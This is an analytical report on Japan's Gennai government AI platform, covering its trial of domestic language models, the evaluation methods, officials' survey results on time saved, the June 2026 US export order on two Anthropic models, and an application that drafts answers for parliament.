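On 2 December 2025, Digital Minister Matsumoto announced that Gennai would make active use of models developed in Japan. The first was PLaMo Translate, from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, which translates only between Japanese and English. The company designed and trained it entirely in Japan instead of adapting a foreign model, according to the Digital Agency's *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"*. The agency's staff received it that month, and other ministries were to receive it from 2026.

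Matsumoto also opened a public call for Japanese models, which ran until the end of January. The Digital Agency's conditions were demanding for an unpaid trial. Developers had to supply their models free of charge throughout fiscal 2026 and provide technical support. The models had to run on the Government Cloud and be secure enough for Confidentiality Level 2 information. Applicants also had to submit test results comparing their models with the main foreign ones, and let the agency publish part of its own evaluation. In return, developers got a chance of a paid contract in fiscal 2027, and the agency considered covering the cloud costs.

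The call defined "domestic" loosely. Applicants could build their model from scratch or develop it from another one, but they had to state which they had done. A Japanese company could therefore enter a model it had adapted from a foreign one. Such a model might write excellent official Japanese, but its developer might still depend on a foreign company for the next version.

Applicants also had to explain how they had collected their training data and kept pirated material out of it. *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus* (Sekiguchi, 2026) notes that a model's development history, its training data and the protection of confidential information are now part of the procurement process. Companies may be reluctant to reveal some of this, since how a developer selects and cleans its data is among its main trade secrets.

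The agency then tested the applicants online. It showed each company 50 previously unseen questions, watched the model answer and collected the results. Some questions tested knowledge of administrative law or the grammar of a famously awkward Japanese sentence, "zō wa hana ga nagai" (roughly, "as for elephants, their noses are long"). One trap question asked for the main provisions of the Tokyo Digital Security Treaty of 2018, which does not exist, to see whether the model would invent them. Another asked which nationality is most prone to laziness. The agency also tested whether models could correctly explain Japanese history and the government's official positions.

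This was a reasonable way to weed out weak models, but a poor way to rank the good ones. The agency drew different questions at random for each company, so some may have had easier ones. Fifty questions are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. A model that answers 40 correctly scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

### Why reports mention seven, five or three models

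The agency selected seven models on 6 March 2026. In May it signed contracts with five companies: NTT Data for tsuzumi 2, SoftBank for Sarashina3 mini, NEC for cotomi v3, Fujitsu for Takane 32B, and Preferred Networks for PLaMo 2.0 Prime. Reports from March therefore give the number as seven, and later ones usually as five.

Judging by the list in aitoolsjp's *Japan's Digital Agency Selects 7 Domestic LLMs for Government AI Platform*, the two that dropped out were a joint entry and Customer Cloud's CC Gov-LLM. The agency has not explained why. Customer Cloud (2026) evidently expected to take part, because on the day of the selection it promised to continue technical preparations with the agency. The obligation to work unpaid for a year may have put some applicants off, or a model may have been hard to run on the Government Cloud, but both explanations are guesses.

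The number three comes from the agency's July announcement that it would run tsuzumi 2, Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime on SAKURA internet's cloud service. The agency still planned to test all five companies' models during the fiscal year, but the July notice gives no details about SoftBank's and NEC's.

These models are fairly small. The developers' paper, *tsuzumi*, reports that tsuzumi 2 has 28.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how a model responds. The developers built it from scratch and trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in several languages, with an emphasis on high-quality Japanese. They also designed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, around Japanese grammar and vocabulary. The model therefore needs fewer tokens for the same Japanese text and is cheaper to run.

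Because tsuzumi 2 is small, a government could run it without building an enormous computing centre. In the common format that uses two bytes for each parameter, the model takes up about 57 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single large data-centre chip.

Preferred Networks has tried to make up for its models' smaller size with better training data. According to a project summary from NEDO, a state body that funds industrial technology, the company used language models to produce high-quality training text for PLaMo 2, aiming to match models nearly ten times larger. A version with 8 billion parameters scored 0.63 on JMMLU, a Japanese multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the company's earlier model with 100 billion parameters scored 0.57. The summary compares PLaMo only with older models, not with the versions of Claude in Gennai.

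The trial uses PLaMo 2.0 Prime, which is already out of date. Preferred Networks officially released PLaMo 3.0 Prime, which has a mode for longer reasoning, on 22 June 2026, according to *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime* (Morishige, 2026). The agency announced its trial of 2.0 Prime the following month. Some delay is hard to avoid when a government has to select, contract for and install a model before testing it, but a poor result for 2.0 Prime would be weak evidence of what the company could supply in 2027.

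### The blind comparison

The trial compares the Japanese models with the foreign models already in Gennai, using the chat at the Digital Agency and several ministries. An official sees answers from different models in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. The Digital Agency planned to have the test environment ready by August and to hold several rounds from September to November 2026.

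Officials might favour a Japanese model out of loyalty, or Claude because of its reputation, if they could see the models' names. The method also tests the models on requests from real users. But it measures which answers officials prefer, and they can prefer a fluent answer that misstates the law. They are least likely to notice such a mistake in fields they don't know, where they most need help.

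The agency said it would evaluate the usefulness, reliability and cost-effectiveness of both the models and SAKURA's cloud. The government's newer Priority Plan adds that the agency should find out what each model is good and bad at and whether it leans towards particular values. The agency's September slides also mention knowledge of law and policy, logical reasoning, handling long documents, following instructions and avoiding invented facts. A blind choice between two answers cannot measure all this, so the agency will need separate tests with known correct answers.

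eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) points out that the agency has not published the number of participants, the mix of tasks, or its methods for counting errors and calculating costs. The sample size matters more than it might seem. Suppose officials make 1,000 comparisons and choose the Japanese answer 52% of the time. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the two sides could well be equal. If the agency divides the same 1,000 comparisons among three Japanese and three foreign models, each of the nine pairings gets only about 111, and the margin grows to about 9 points.

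It also matters which foreign model a Japanese model is compared with. Beating Nova Lite would only show that it is better than a cheap model, whereas a model that matches Claude Sonnet 4.6 could take over much of the chat. An average over all the foreign models would hide this difference. eWEEK adds that the results would be more useful if they separated the models' performance from that of SAKURA's cloud, because organisations using a different cloud may otherwise struggle to apply them.

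The agency promised to give the companies feedback and publish a summary of the results in winter 2026. None had appeared by early December.

### From the trial to paid contracts

The agency intended to open a new public call in November 2026 for the paid contracts planned for fiscal 2027, then test the applicants and choose from among them. In the first call, it had already asked companies how much they would charge and whether they would charge by subscription, by usage or as a single payment.

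The call was due in the same month as the last rounds of the comparison, so companies had little time to improve their models in response to officials' choices. eWEEK notes that the agency has not explained how the results will affect what individual ministries buy.

A bad trial result is unlikely to stop the purchases altogether. By March 2026, before the trial began, the Digital Agency had already scheduled paid use of Japanese models. The trial can influence which Japanese models the government buys and for which tasks, but it has less influence over whether the government buys any.

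The agency can support Japanese developers and still choose models on performance if it uses Japanese models for the tasks they do well. It already does this with PLaMo Translate. The multi-model system planned for fiscal 2027 is meant to select models based on the difficulty, urgency and cost of each task, so a small Japanese model could summarise a routine memo while a stronger foreign one analyses a complicated legal question.

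### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched them three days earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't orders Anthropic to disable its newest AI models worldwide*. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used national security export controls, and that the ban covered every foreign national, even those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers.

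Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that foreign governments were among those blocked, and described the measure as a licensing regime. Nield's *US government orders Anthropic to block access to Mythos 5* reported that the US government was concerned about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's other models remained available.

The complete shutdown did not last. Anthropic said in June that it was working to restore access, and in November it announced new versions of both models in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". It is less clear whether the Commerce Department withdrew the order, narrowed it or began to license foreign users, and therefore on what terms a foreign government could now use these models.

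The order did not interrupt Gennai. The agency's lists from before and after June contain neither Fable nor Mythos, and eWEEK reported that Gennai still offered Nova Lite and several Claude models in July. Using the older models that some of the agency's staff had complained about in 2025 made Gennai less exposed to an order against the newest ones.

But the order did show that the risk was real. Gennai's models process requests in Japanese data centres, but that would not have protected Gennai, because the order applied to foreign users wherever they were. In July a Kyodo story in the South China Morning Post said the episode had highlighted the danger of relying on AI from overseas. In its new AI plans that month, the government stressed the ability to withstand a cut-off. But the order cannot have been the original reason for bringing Japanese models into Gennai, since Matsumoto had opened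 the public call six months earlier.

### Could Japan pass on American models?

If Japan ran Gennai for a ministry in Jakarta as it does for its own ministries, Gennai would send an Indonesian official's request to Claude, and the answer would come back through Japan. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may also have to prevent this kind of indirect access to an export-controlled model, including access through internal tools and agents. Routing requests through a Japanese website would not necessarily remove the need for an American licence.

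The June order covered none of the models in Gennai, so it would not have prevented such an arrangement. Japan would still need its suppliers to agree, because a contract for Japanese civil servants is unlikely to cover those of another country. Japan also could not promise another government lasting access. If Washington extended its controls to these models, Japan would be a foreign user too and might lose access at the same time.

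The foreign government could more simply install Gennai's software and sign its own contract with Amazon or another provider. Japan would then supply the website, some applications and advice, but the foreign government would depend on American companies just as much as before. A government that wanted Gennai mainly to escape that dependence would gain very little.

### A version with only Japanese models

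Japan could avoid the problem by exporting Gennai with only Japanese models. The chat would lose Claude and Nova Lite, and the general translation tool would lose Claude. PLaMo Translate could not replace Claude there because it handles only Japanese and English. The results of the blind comparison would indicate how much worse the chat would become, but only for officials writing in Japanese. A model that performed as well as Claude in Japanese could do much worse in another language.

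The call for Japanese models was limited to models that handle text, and excluded those that work only with images, sound, video or program code. Gennai also generates and describes images and transcribes recordings, so an all-Japanese version would have to leave out these features or use other Japanese models for them.

Agents are probably the hardest part to replace. They have to choose tools correctly many times in a row, so small error rates add up. A model that takes the right step 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 98%, it would do so about 13% of the time. Real agents do better because they can notice and correct some of their errors, but a model that seems slightly weaker in a chat may still be much weaker as an agent. The blind comparison, as described in the published plan, covers the chat and would not reveal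 such a gap.

Japanese developers are working on this. Morishige's one-day test of PLaMo 3.0 Prime included tool use and a connection to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. The test is far from enough to show that an official could trust PLaMo with hundreds of steps, but the models Japan could offer in 2027 should be better than those in the 2026 trial.

### How much does it help to be able to switch?

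The agency hopes to guard against a cut-off by keeping Gennai's models replaceable, with the help of the system planned for fiscal 2027. This is a sensible precaution, because if Anthropic had an outage, officials could keep working with Nova Lite, though its answers might be worse.

However, Claude and Nova Lite come from two American companies, so switching from one to the other would not help if a US export order covered both. Only a model from outside the United States, running on a cloud that the US government does not control, would protect Gennai from such an order. The trial of Japanese models on SAKURA's cloud is therefore worth more to Japan than another American model would be, even a better one.

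A substitute model also has to be ready before anyone needs it. Developers write an application's instructions for a particular model, and a different one may not follow all of them or may return a table in the wrong format. Officials' skills for agents could have the same problem. The agency would need to test its important applications on the second model regularly and have enough computing power to move 180,000 people to it. A small test environment for a few ministries does not yet meet those requirements.

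The same design would let a foreign government connect Gennai to an American model, a Japanese one or one from its own country, and switch later. But if it chose a Japanese model running on servers in Japan, it would still depend on a foreign supplier. The agency's next open-source release is to include a kit for running models on SAKURA's cloud, but not the models themselves, so the foreign government would have to reach an agreement with a company such as NTT Data or Fujitsu. The safest option would be a licence to keep a copy of the model on its own servers, so that nobody in Washington or Tokyo could switch it off.

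## What has the trial with 180,000 officials shown?

In a Digital Agency survey in August and September 2026, most officials who use Gennai at least once a week said they like it, and just over half of them said it saves them an hour or more a week. The agency has not yet shown how many of the 180,000 officials use Gennai regularly, or how much time the government saves overall.

### Who has access and who uses it

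The Digital Agency's staff started using Gennai in May 2025. From January 2026, several hundred people in some other ministries tried it, according to AiSeek's *「源内」、全府省庁約18万人を対象に大規模実証へ* (2026). The large trial opened to about 100,000 officials on 29 May, according to the agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI”*. The trial ends in March 2027, after which the ministries are due to pay for regular use.

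The 180,000 officials work in 39 government bodies and make up about 30% of Japan's 590,000 national public servants. According to the Digital Agency's March plan, they include everyone at ministry headquarters and some staff in regional offices.

Nearly all of the officials may have had access by late October. On 29 October the agency offered a prototype for drafting answers to parliament to about 180,000 officials, according to AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* (2026). But that number matches the trial's target, so it may be the target rather than a new count.

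Officials also have to register before they can use Gennai. About 75,000 of the 180,000 (42%) had done so by September, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のシステム経費、4年で4割増の1兆300億円 財政審「源内」の重複投資も指摘* (2026). The public figures for the trial don't include the number of weekly users, though the agency could probably produce it because it has a dashboard that tracks usage.

### The first three months at the Digital Agency

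The Digital Agency did publish weekly counts for its own staff. From May to July 2025, about 950 of its 1,200 staff used Gennai at least once, making more than 65,000 requests, or about 70 each. Usage was very uneven. According to the agency's report on the period, 184 people made at least 100 requests over the three months, while 304 made fewer than ten.

About 350 people, or 29% of the staff, used Gennai in an average week. This number stayed fairly steady, and the agency concluded that regular use had taken hold. However, requests fell from 6,907 by 350 people in the week of 26 May to 4,637 by 383 people in the week of 14 July. The agency notes that staff transfers, busy periods in parliament, changes to the website and users' growing skill may have affected the figures. Skilled users may need fewer attempts to get a good answer, but some people may also have found fewer uses for Gennai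 than they expected.

In the staff survey at the end of the three months, 87 of the 110 respondents said Gennai helped make their work more efficient. The claim that about 80% of staff found it helpful comes from this survey. But 80 of the respondents said they used Gennai several times a week or every day, whereas only 29% of all staff used it even once in an average week. The survey shows that frequent users found Gennai helpful, which is unsurprising because people rarely keep using an optional tool that doesn't help them.

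### The survey of October 2026

The agency surveyed officials across the government online from 21 August to 18 September 2026 and published the results on 30 October. It received 6,439 responses, equal to about 3.6% of the officials in the trial, with 3,972 from regional offices and 2,467 from headquarters. Most respondents held junior or middle-ranking posts. The most detailed news account of the survey is 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026).

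Of the respondents, 3,078 (47.8%) used Gennai at least once a week, but only 669 of them used it almost every day. Another 2,012 (31.2%) used it rarely or never, and 1,349 (21%) had not registered. News reports often mention the 31.2% but leave out the unregistered officials, which makes it look as if the remaining 68.8% were users.

The agency asked only the 3,078 weekly users how satisfied they were and how much time they saved. Of these, 16% were very satisfied and 55.7% fairly satisfied, which gives the published figure of 71.7%. About 9% were dissatisfied, and the rest had no clear opinion. The agency did not put these questions to officials who had tried Gennai and given up on it, although they were the most likely to be dissatisfied. The satisfied users make up about a third of everyone who answered the survey.

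About 1,670 weekly users saved at least an hour a week, which is 54.4% of the weekly users but only 26% of all respondents. Jiji Press' *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026) incorrectly reported that over half of the respondents saved that much time.

The benefit weekly users mentioned most often was help with first drafts. Nearly half said they could produce one quickly instead of starting from nothing. About a third said they could get up to speed faster in an unfamiliar field, and a similar share said they could find what they needed in large amounts of text. One official reported finishing a set of guidelines in about three months without a contractor, when such work had previously taken a contractor six months to a year. This is a single case, and the agency has not published the guidelines or said how good they are.

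### How the agency calculated 1.83 hours

The survey did not ask officials for an exact number of hours. They chose a range, and the agency replaced each range with a single value, usually the midpoint. Multiplying each value by the share of users who chose it gives its contribution to the average:

| Change in weekly working time | Share of weekly users | Hours counted | Contribution to the average |
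|---|---|---|---|
| Saved 1 to 3 hours | 35.1% | 2 | 0.702 |
| Saved 3 to 5 hours | 10.9% | 4 | 0.436 |
| Saved 5 to 10 hours | 5.2% | 7.5 | 0.390 |
| Saved 10 hours or more | 3.2% | 10 | 0.320 |
| Changed by less than 1 hour | 34.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Don't know | 10.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Added 1 to 3 hours | 0.6% | −2 | −0.012 |
| Added 3 hours or more | 0.1% | −3 | −0.003 |

The contributions add up to 1.83 hours, or 110 minutes. The average therefore covers all weekly users, including those who saved no time, but excludes anyone who uses Gennai less often.

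The agency made some cautious choices, such as counting "don't know" as zero and "10 hours or more" as exactly ten. Even so, the average is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. It would be about 1.2 hours if everyone who reported a saving was at the bottom of their range, and about 2.4 hours if they were all at the top, still counting the highest group as ten. The 8.4% of users who reported saving five hours or more account for almost two-fifths of the average, so a few overestimates in this group would raise it noticeably.

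### How much time might the whole government save?

The average weekly user saves 1.83 hours a week, but this figure does not apply to all 180,000 officials in the trial, some of whom have not registered. If every official did save that much, the total would be about 329,000 hours a week, or the work of more than 8,000 full-time staff at 40 hours a week.

A more careful attempt might start with the 100,000 people who had access in May and remove the 31.2% who rarely or never use Gennai. That leaves 68,800 people and about 126,000 hours. This is still too high, because the 68,800 include a share of unregistered officials. The total falls further if it includes only weekly users:

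| Who is assumed to save 1.83 hours | People | Hours saved a week |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the trial | 180,000 | 329,000 |
| 68.8% of those with access in May | 68,800 | 126,000 |
| 47.8% of those with access in May | 47,800 | 87,000 |
| 60.5% of those registered in September | 45,400 | 83,000 |

The last row is the most reasonable estimate, because it uses the number of officials registered in the month the survey ended. Of the respondents who had registered, 60.5% used Gennai every week. If the same was true of all 75,000 registered officials, about 45,400 used it weekly, or a quarter of everyone in the trial. That is close to the 29% that the agency counted among its own staff in 2025.

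The total of 83,000 hours a week is about a quarter of the larger figure. It equals the work of about 2,000 full-time staff, or 28 minutes a week for each official in the trial. The true total may be higher if the number of users has grown since September, or lower because registered officials who answered a survey about Gennai probably use it more than those who did not.

### Is it worth the money?

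The agency has not published a separate cost for the trial. The 4.4 billion yen in the supplementary budget, which also pays for other parts of Government AI, comes to about 24,000 yen for each official in the trial, or 59,000 yen for each one who had registered by September. That sum may leave out some costs, because the agency's own staff built many of the applications.

Assuming an hour of an official's time costs the government 3,000 yen, saving 83,000 hours a week is worth about 250 million yen a week. At that rate, the savings would cover the 4.4 billion yen in about 18 weeks, or about 70 weeks if officials really save only a quarter of the time they reported. Gennai could therefore be good value even if officials somewhat overstated the time they saved, but not if they greatly overstated it.

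The government has not committed to funding the next stage. The agency's fiscal 2027 budget request for Gennai does not include an amount. In March the agency planned to move Gennai to regular use that fiscal year, but the Priority Plan that the cabinet adopted in July commits the government only to considering it. The government first wants to check whether Gennai is worth its cost and compare it with commercial models.

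On 20 November the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister, criticised the project. It supported officials using AI, but found that some of Gennai's functions are similar to one another or could be replaced by private services. It asked the government to decide what it needs to build itself and to quantify the benefits, 日本時事新聞 reports. The finance ministry's advisers have an interest in lower spending, but their request is reasonable. A saving of 1.83 hours could be enough to justify buying an AI assistant but not developing a new one.

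### Can officials judge how much time they save?

The estimate depends on officials' impressions, which the agency did not check against work records. People can easily remember the half hour that Gennai saved on a draft and forget failed attempts on other days. They also have to guess how long the work would have taken without it, which is especially hard for a task they would not otherwise have done. Some may have known that their ministry wanted good results.

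People who like a tool are also more likely to answer questions about it. In this survey, 79% of respondents had registered for Gennai, compared with 42% of all officials in the trial. Some officials may not yet have had access when the agency ran the survey, but the gap is so large that the respondents were almost certainly not typical. The last estimate above corrects for registration, but not for differences in enthusiasm among registered users.

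The survey also had no comparison group. Officials' workloads change with the seasons and the parliamentary calendar, so their hours might have fallen in late summer even without Gennai. Because officials got access at different times, the agency could have compared how long similar work took those with Gennai and those still waiting for it. It has not published such a comparison.

Even a comparison between ministries would not have shown the difference between using AI and not using it. By December 2025 every ministry was already using some form of generative AI, and 18 of 25 had made it available throughout the organisation, according to a report for the Digital Agency's advisory board. Some officials may have compared Gennai with working unaided, and others with their previous tool. If an official was already saving an hour a week with another product, the government would gain little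 from the official saving the same hour with Gennai.

Checking the output also takes time. Among weekly users, 31% had received inaccurate or unreliable answers, and 20% found it a burden to correct or rework the output. Users' estimates of time saved should include this work, because the agency asked about the overall change in working time. But they would not include the time a manager later spends correcting a bad draft, or the effects of an error that nobody notices.

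Overtime records could provide a rough check. National civil servants worked an average of 224 hours of overtime in fiscal 2025. A saving of 1.83 hours a week adds up to about 88 hours over 48 working weeks, so if regular users went home earlier, their overtime should fall noticeably. If it doesn't, Gennai could still be useful. Officials told the agency they used the saved time to examine issues more thoroughly or do work they had previously neglected. Some spent longer on a task because AI allowed them to aim higher, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026). The agency would then have to show that the work had improved, which is harder to measure than overtime.

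### Why many officials don't use it

The agency believes that some officials have simply had no particular reason or occasion to start. It asked the 3,361 respondents who had not registered or who rarely or never used Gennai to choose their reasons, and they could choose more than one:

- 1,166 did not know how to use it.
- 994 regularly used another AI service.
- 925 saw no need for Gennai in their work.
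- 547 said the nature of their work or position gave them no need for AI.
- 271 did not have an account.
- 53 said their manager or organisation did not encourage it.

These answers only partly support the agency's explanation. Lack of knowledge was the most common reason, and training should help with that. But the trial's original plan already included training sessions, reminders and short instructional videos. After about three months, many people still did not know how to use Gennai, which suggests that the training had not reached them or had not worked.

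The most common reason registered officials rarely or never used Gennai was that they already used another AI service, 日本時事新聞 reports. Training is unlikely to win them over, as they may already be good at using AI and prefer a different product. This is a problem for the argument that ministries need Gennai, though it is hardly a failure for the government's aim of getting officials used to AI.

The agency plans to offer basic training to people who have not registered or rarely use the system. Regular users mostly asked for examples of good uses and advice on writing requests. To help them, the agency is relying heavily on the agent environment it began introducing in October. This environment addresses two common complaints because it can show the web addresses and files behind an answer and can handle files of several hundred megabytes. The agency also expects the planned library of shared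 skills to help.

More training could also make the workload fairer. One respondent worried that officials who can use AI would get the work of colleagues who can't or won't. The agency is also concerned that the gap in results and productivity between the two groups will grow. Neither problem would show up in the average time saved, because an official who finishes early may be given someone else's work.

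The agency plans a second survey for around January 2027, followed by an overall assessment of the trial. If the average saving rises, it will be hard to tell whether agents, training or a different group of respondents caused the change. The agency could make the result more useful by surveying some of the same people again and comparing their answers with records of how often they used Gennai.

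### What a foreign government could conclude

The trial is good evidence that a government can introduce a system like Gennai quickly. In about four months, the number of registered users grew from around a thousand to about 75,000, across dozens of organisations with their own rules. A foreign government should expect that, as in the trial, fewer employees will use the system than have access to it. If it pays for every employee but only a quarter use the system each week, the cost per weekly user is four times the price per employee.

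Help with drafts and long documents would probably be useful in other countries too, provided the models work well in the local language. But in 2025 the Digital Agency's staff mostly used Gennai's general tools, such as chat, drafting, summarising and proofreading, which foreign governments could also get from many commercial assistants. The survey does not show that Gennai saves more time than these assistants, and the blind comparison of models cannot, because it tests individual answers and not whole systems.

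Before paying for Gennai, a foreign government should ask Japan how many people in each ministry use it each week, how much it costs to run in total, and what any comparison with commercial products found. It could also run its own test by giving Gennai to some offices and a commercial assistant to others, then measuring how long the same tasks take, including the time spent checking the output. A few hundred officials would be enough to start, and the test would give that government better evidence than another survey in Japan.

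## Can officials rely on Gennai for answers to parliament?

Officials can use Gennai to find the government's earlier answers and write a first draft, but they can't rely on it to get the answer right. The Digital Agency released a trial application for this work in October 2026. The agency does not guarantee that the drafts are accurate, and by early December it had not published how often they contain mistakes or how long they take to check.

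### Why the work goes on past midnight

Members of the Diet send their questions to the ministries before a committee meets. Officials ask the lawmaker what is behind a question, look up what the government has said on the subject, and draft an answer for the minister. They then agree the text with any other ministries involved and get their superiors' approval. Officials usually write several versions to cover possible follow-up questions, according to CDO Magazine's *Japan to Roll Out Government-Built AI Tool to Ease Bureaucrats’ Workload* (2026). The answer must be consistent with earlier ones, because a minister who contradicts them may accidentally seem to announce a change of policy.

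Most questions arrive in reasonable time. In early 2025, half came at least two days before the committee met and another 46% came by 6 p.m. the day before, according to *令和７年国会対応業務に関する調査 結果* (2025), a survey by the Cabinet personnel bureau (内閣人事局). But a few late questions can keep a whole office waiting. In the bureau's 2026 survey of 26 ministries and agencies, officials could start on the last answer for a committee day at 6:28 p.m. on average, and finished all the answers at 1:27 a.m. *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports these figures and gives the fullest account of the new application.

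CDO Magazine reports that central government officials work an average of 376 hours of overtime a year, and other public employees 181. It attributes both figures to the National Personnel Authority, which oversees civil servants' working conditions. The second group is probably only national officials outside ministry headquarters. That would fit the average of 224 hours for all national civil servants in fiscal 2025, if about 22% of them worked at headquarters. The figures don't show how much of the overtime comes from the Diet. The Authority's 2026 summary (人事院, 2026) includes help for more ministries to minimise overtime beyond limits such as 100 hours a month.

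### From a question to a draft

Gennai already had an application for searching the Diet's minutes. An official types an ordinary question, and the application extracts keywords, tries them in different combinations, and ranks past exchanges by relevance. The Digital Agency's *[Explanation of Government AI GENAI App] Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026) uses the example of whether a baby's My Number Card, the national identity card, needs a photo. The application also searched for "under 1 year old" and found that only infants below that age are exempt. A search for "baby" alone might have missed this.

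The new application covers more of the process. It became available on 29 October, according to AiSeek's *Digital Agency offers prototype AI tool to help draft Diet answers* (2026), though other reports give 30 October, the day the agency published its documents on it. An official can use it for each stage of the work:

1. The official enters the lawmaker's question, and the application sets out its main points and what the lawmaker wants to know.
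2. It suggests what to clarify with the lawmaker, such as the background to the question.
3. The official puts past answers and other documents into a library, which the application searches and organises.
4. It writes one or more drafts, and the official edits them.
5. It suggests likely follow-up questions and checks the draft for contradictions with earlier answers and reference documents.
6. The official exports the draft to Word, then clears it with other ministries and superiors in the usual way.

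The application can produce several drafts within minutes, and officials can adjust them to the minister, the committee and the level of detail required. It has a "policy explanation" mode and a "political judgment" mode, according to *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers*. The second name seems to conflict with the agency's rule that officials make the policy judgments. The mode is meant to adjust the writing style, but in parliament a small change of wording can change policy. For example, adding "this year" to "we will consider it" gives the promise a deadline.

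The contradiction check can only compare a draft with documents it has access to, so it could miss a conflict with an answer that nobody has added to the library. Officials can save finished answers there for later use, which should spare them a lot of repeated work. But if a saved answer contains a mistake, the application may use it as a source for later answers, and the check may flag a correct draft as inconsistent.

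### What the evaluation has measured

NTT Docomo Business has been developing the application for the agency since April 2026. The agency recruited 102 officials with experience of this work from 16 ministries to evaluate it. They commented on the screen layout, ease of use and the functions they needed, and the developers have made some of the requested changes.

In July, 39 junior officials from 15 ministries tried a prototype at a three-day workshop. 日本時事新聞 reports that about 80% of those who answered a survey afterwards wanted to use it. This is good evidence of demand, but people can want a tool after a short trial without knowing how often it is wrong. If the survey covered only the workshop, 80% is at most about 31 people.

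The agency could measure accuracy with questions that ministries have already answered. It could remove the real answers from the library, have the application draft new ones, and ask the 102 evaluators to mark every omission and false statement. It has not published a test like this.

Officials are trying the application on real questions in the autumn session of the Diet, which opened on 5 October and is due to end on 12 December. The agency wants to assess how useful the application is, how easy it is to use and how good its drafts are. It had not published any results by early December. The agency plans to improve the application and release the full version for the ordinary session that starts in January 2027. That leaves a few weeks at most to fix and retest any serious problems officials find.

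### The dispute over AI-drafted answers

Officials were using Gennai for Diet answers well before the new application existed. On 3 April 2026 Matsumoto, then digital minister, told the upper house's Budget Committee that the government would use AI to help draft its answers. "I want to be among the first to use it," he said, according to *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. In May he told an upper house plenary session that Gennai had drafted the answer he was giving.

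He was replying to Mizuho Umemura of the Sanseito party, who had asked how much officials had used AI for that day's answer. She warned against answers becoming formulaic, Digital Today reports. Matsumoto said he could not put a number on AI's share of the work. Staff had drafted his answer with Gennai and checked the facts, and he had given final approval. He expected answers to become less formulaic because staff would have more time to think about the content.

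Umemura's worry is reasonable, since an application that drafts from past answers will tend to repeat them. But officials also repeated past answers before they had AI, because the government wants its answers to be consistent. Whether answers improve depends on how officials use the time they save, and they may well use it to move on to the next question.

A newspaper editorial on 31 May criticised the use of AI for this work, and Matsumoto responded at a press conference on 2 June. SendTech Times' *Japan’s Gennai AI Push Tests Public-Sector Guardrails For Diet Answers* summarises his reply. He denied that Gennai only recycles material from the internet, and pointed to the government's planned collection of official documents. But he agreed that parliamentary debate would lose its meaning if both the questioner and the minister relied on AI. He also welcomed the editorial's call for lawmakers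 to send their questions earlier.

Matsumoto said the government should avoid using AI output unchanged "as far as possible", and that any text it did use directly would need even closer checking. He also said that he reads out a prepared answer in plenary sessions but speaks in his own words in committees. He is therefore more likely to repeat a draft's mistake word for word in a plenary session than in committee, where he might leave it out or put it in different words.

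The agency's rules for the new application are a little firmer than his remarks, as are the Gennai Standards. Under the rules, officials have to check each draft against the source documents, past answers and government policy.

### What checking can catch

An official who checks a draft against its sources should catch a wrong date, an invented law or a misquoted minister, but an outdated answer is harder to spot. If the government changed the rule on babies' photos after a minister had explained it to the Diet, the application might find the old explanation and write a draft that agrees with it. The official would notice only if they knew about the change or looked up the current rule.

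The minister's approval adds less protection against such mistakes. A minister can judge whether an answer expresses the right policy, but is unlikely to check its sources the night before a debate. The official and the minister also start from the same draft, so they can easily overlook the same gap. For an important answer, a second official could search for earlier statements before seeing the draft. That would be a much better check, but it would take some of the time the application saved.

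By early December, there were no public reports of a wrong answer in the Diet being traced to Gennai. This is only weak evidence that the drafts are reliable, because officials may correct mistakes before the public sees them and lawmakers usually can't tell which answers began as AI drafts. In the agency's survey, 31% of weekly users reported inaccurate or unreliable answers, but they were describing all kinds of work, so that figure is not an error rate for Diet answers.

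### Can it get officials home earlier?

The personnel bureau's surveys give the agency a useful baseline. They cover periods when the budget committees were meeting, and the times are averages for each committee day:

| Diet session | Officials could start the last answer | All answers finished | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 7:54 p.m. | 2:56 a.m. | 7 h 2 min |
| Ordinary session 2023 | 6:26 p.m. | 1:42 a.m. | 7 h 16 min |
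| Autumn 2023 | 6:26 p.m. | 1:31 a.m. | 7 h 5 min |
| Ordinary session 2024 | 6:18 p.m. | 12:48 a.m. | 6 h 30 min |
| Ordinary session 2025 | 6:32 p.m. | 1:48 a.m. | 7 h 16 min |
| Special session 2026 | 6:28 p.m. | 1:27 a.m. | 6 h 59 min |

Officials finished 89 minutes earlier in 2026 than in autumn 2022, almost entirely because they could start 86 minutes earlier. The work took about as long as before. This supports the editorial's point about sending questions sooner, and the application cannot influence when they are sent. Matsumoto himself said that some questions arrive at 6 or 7 p.m. and that the work can go on late into the night even with Gennai.

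To finish by midnight without starting earlier, officials would have to cut the seven hours by 87 minutes, or about a fifth. That seems possible, but the seven hours also include agreeing the text with other ministries and waiting for approval, which the application leaves to people. So it would have to save more than a fifth of the time spent on research, drafting and checking.

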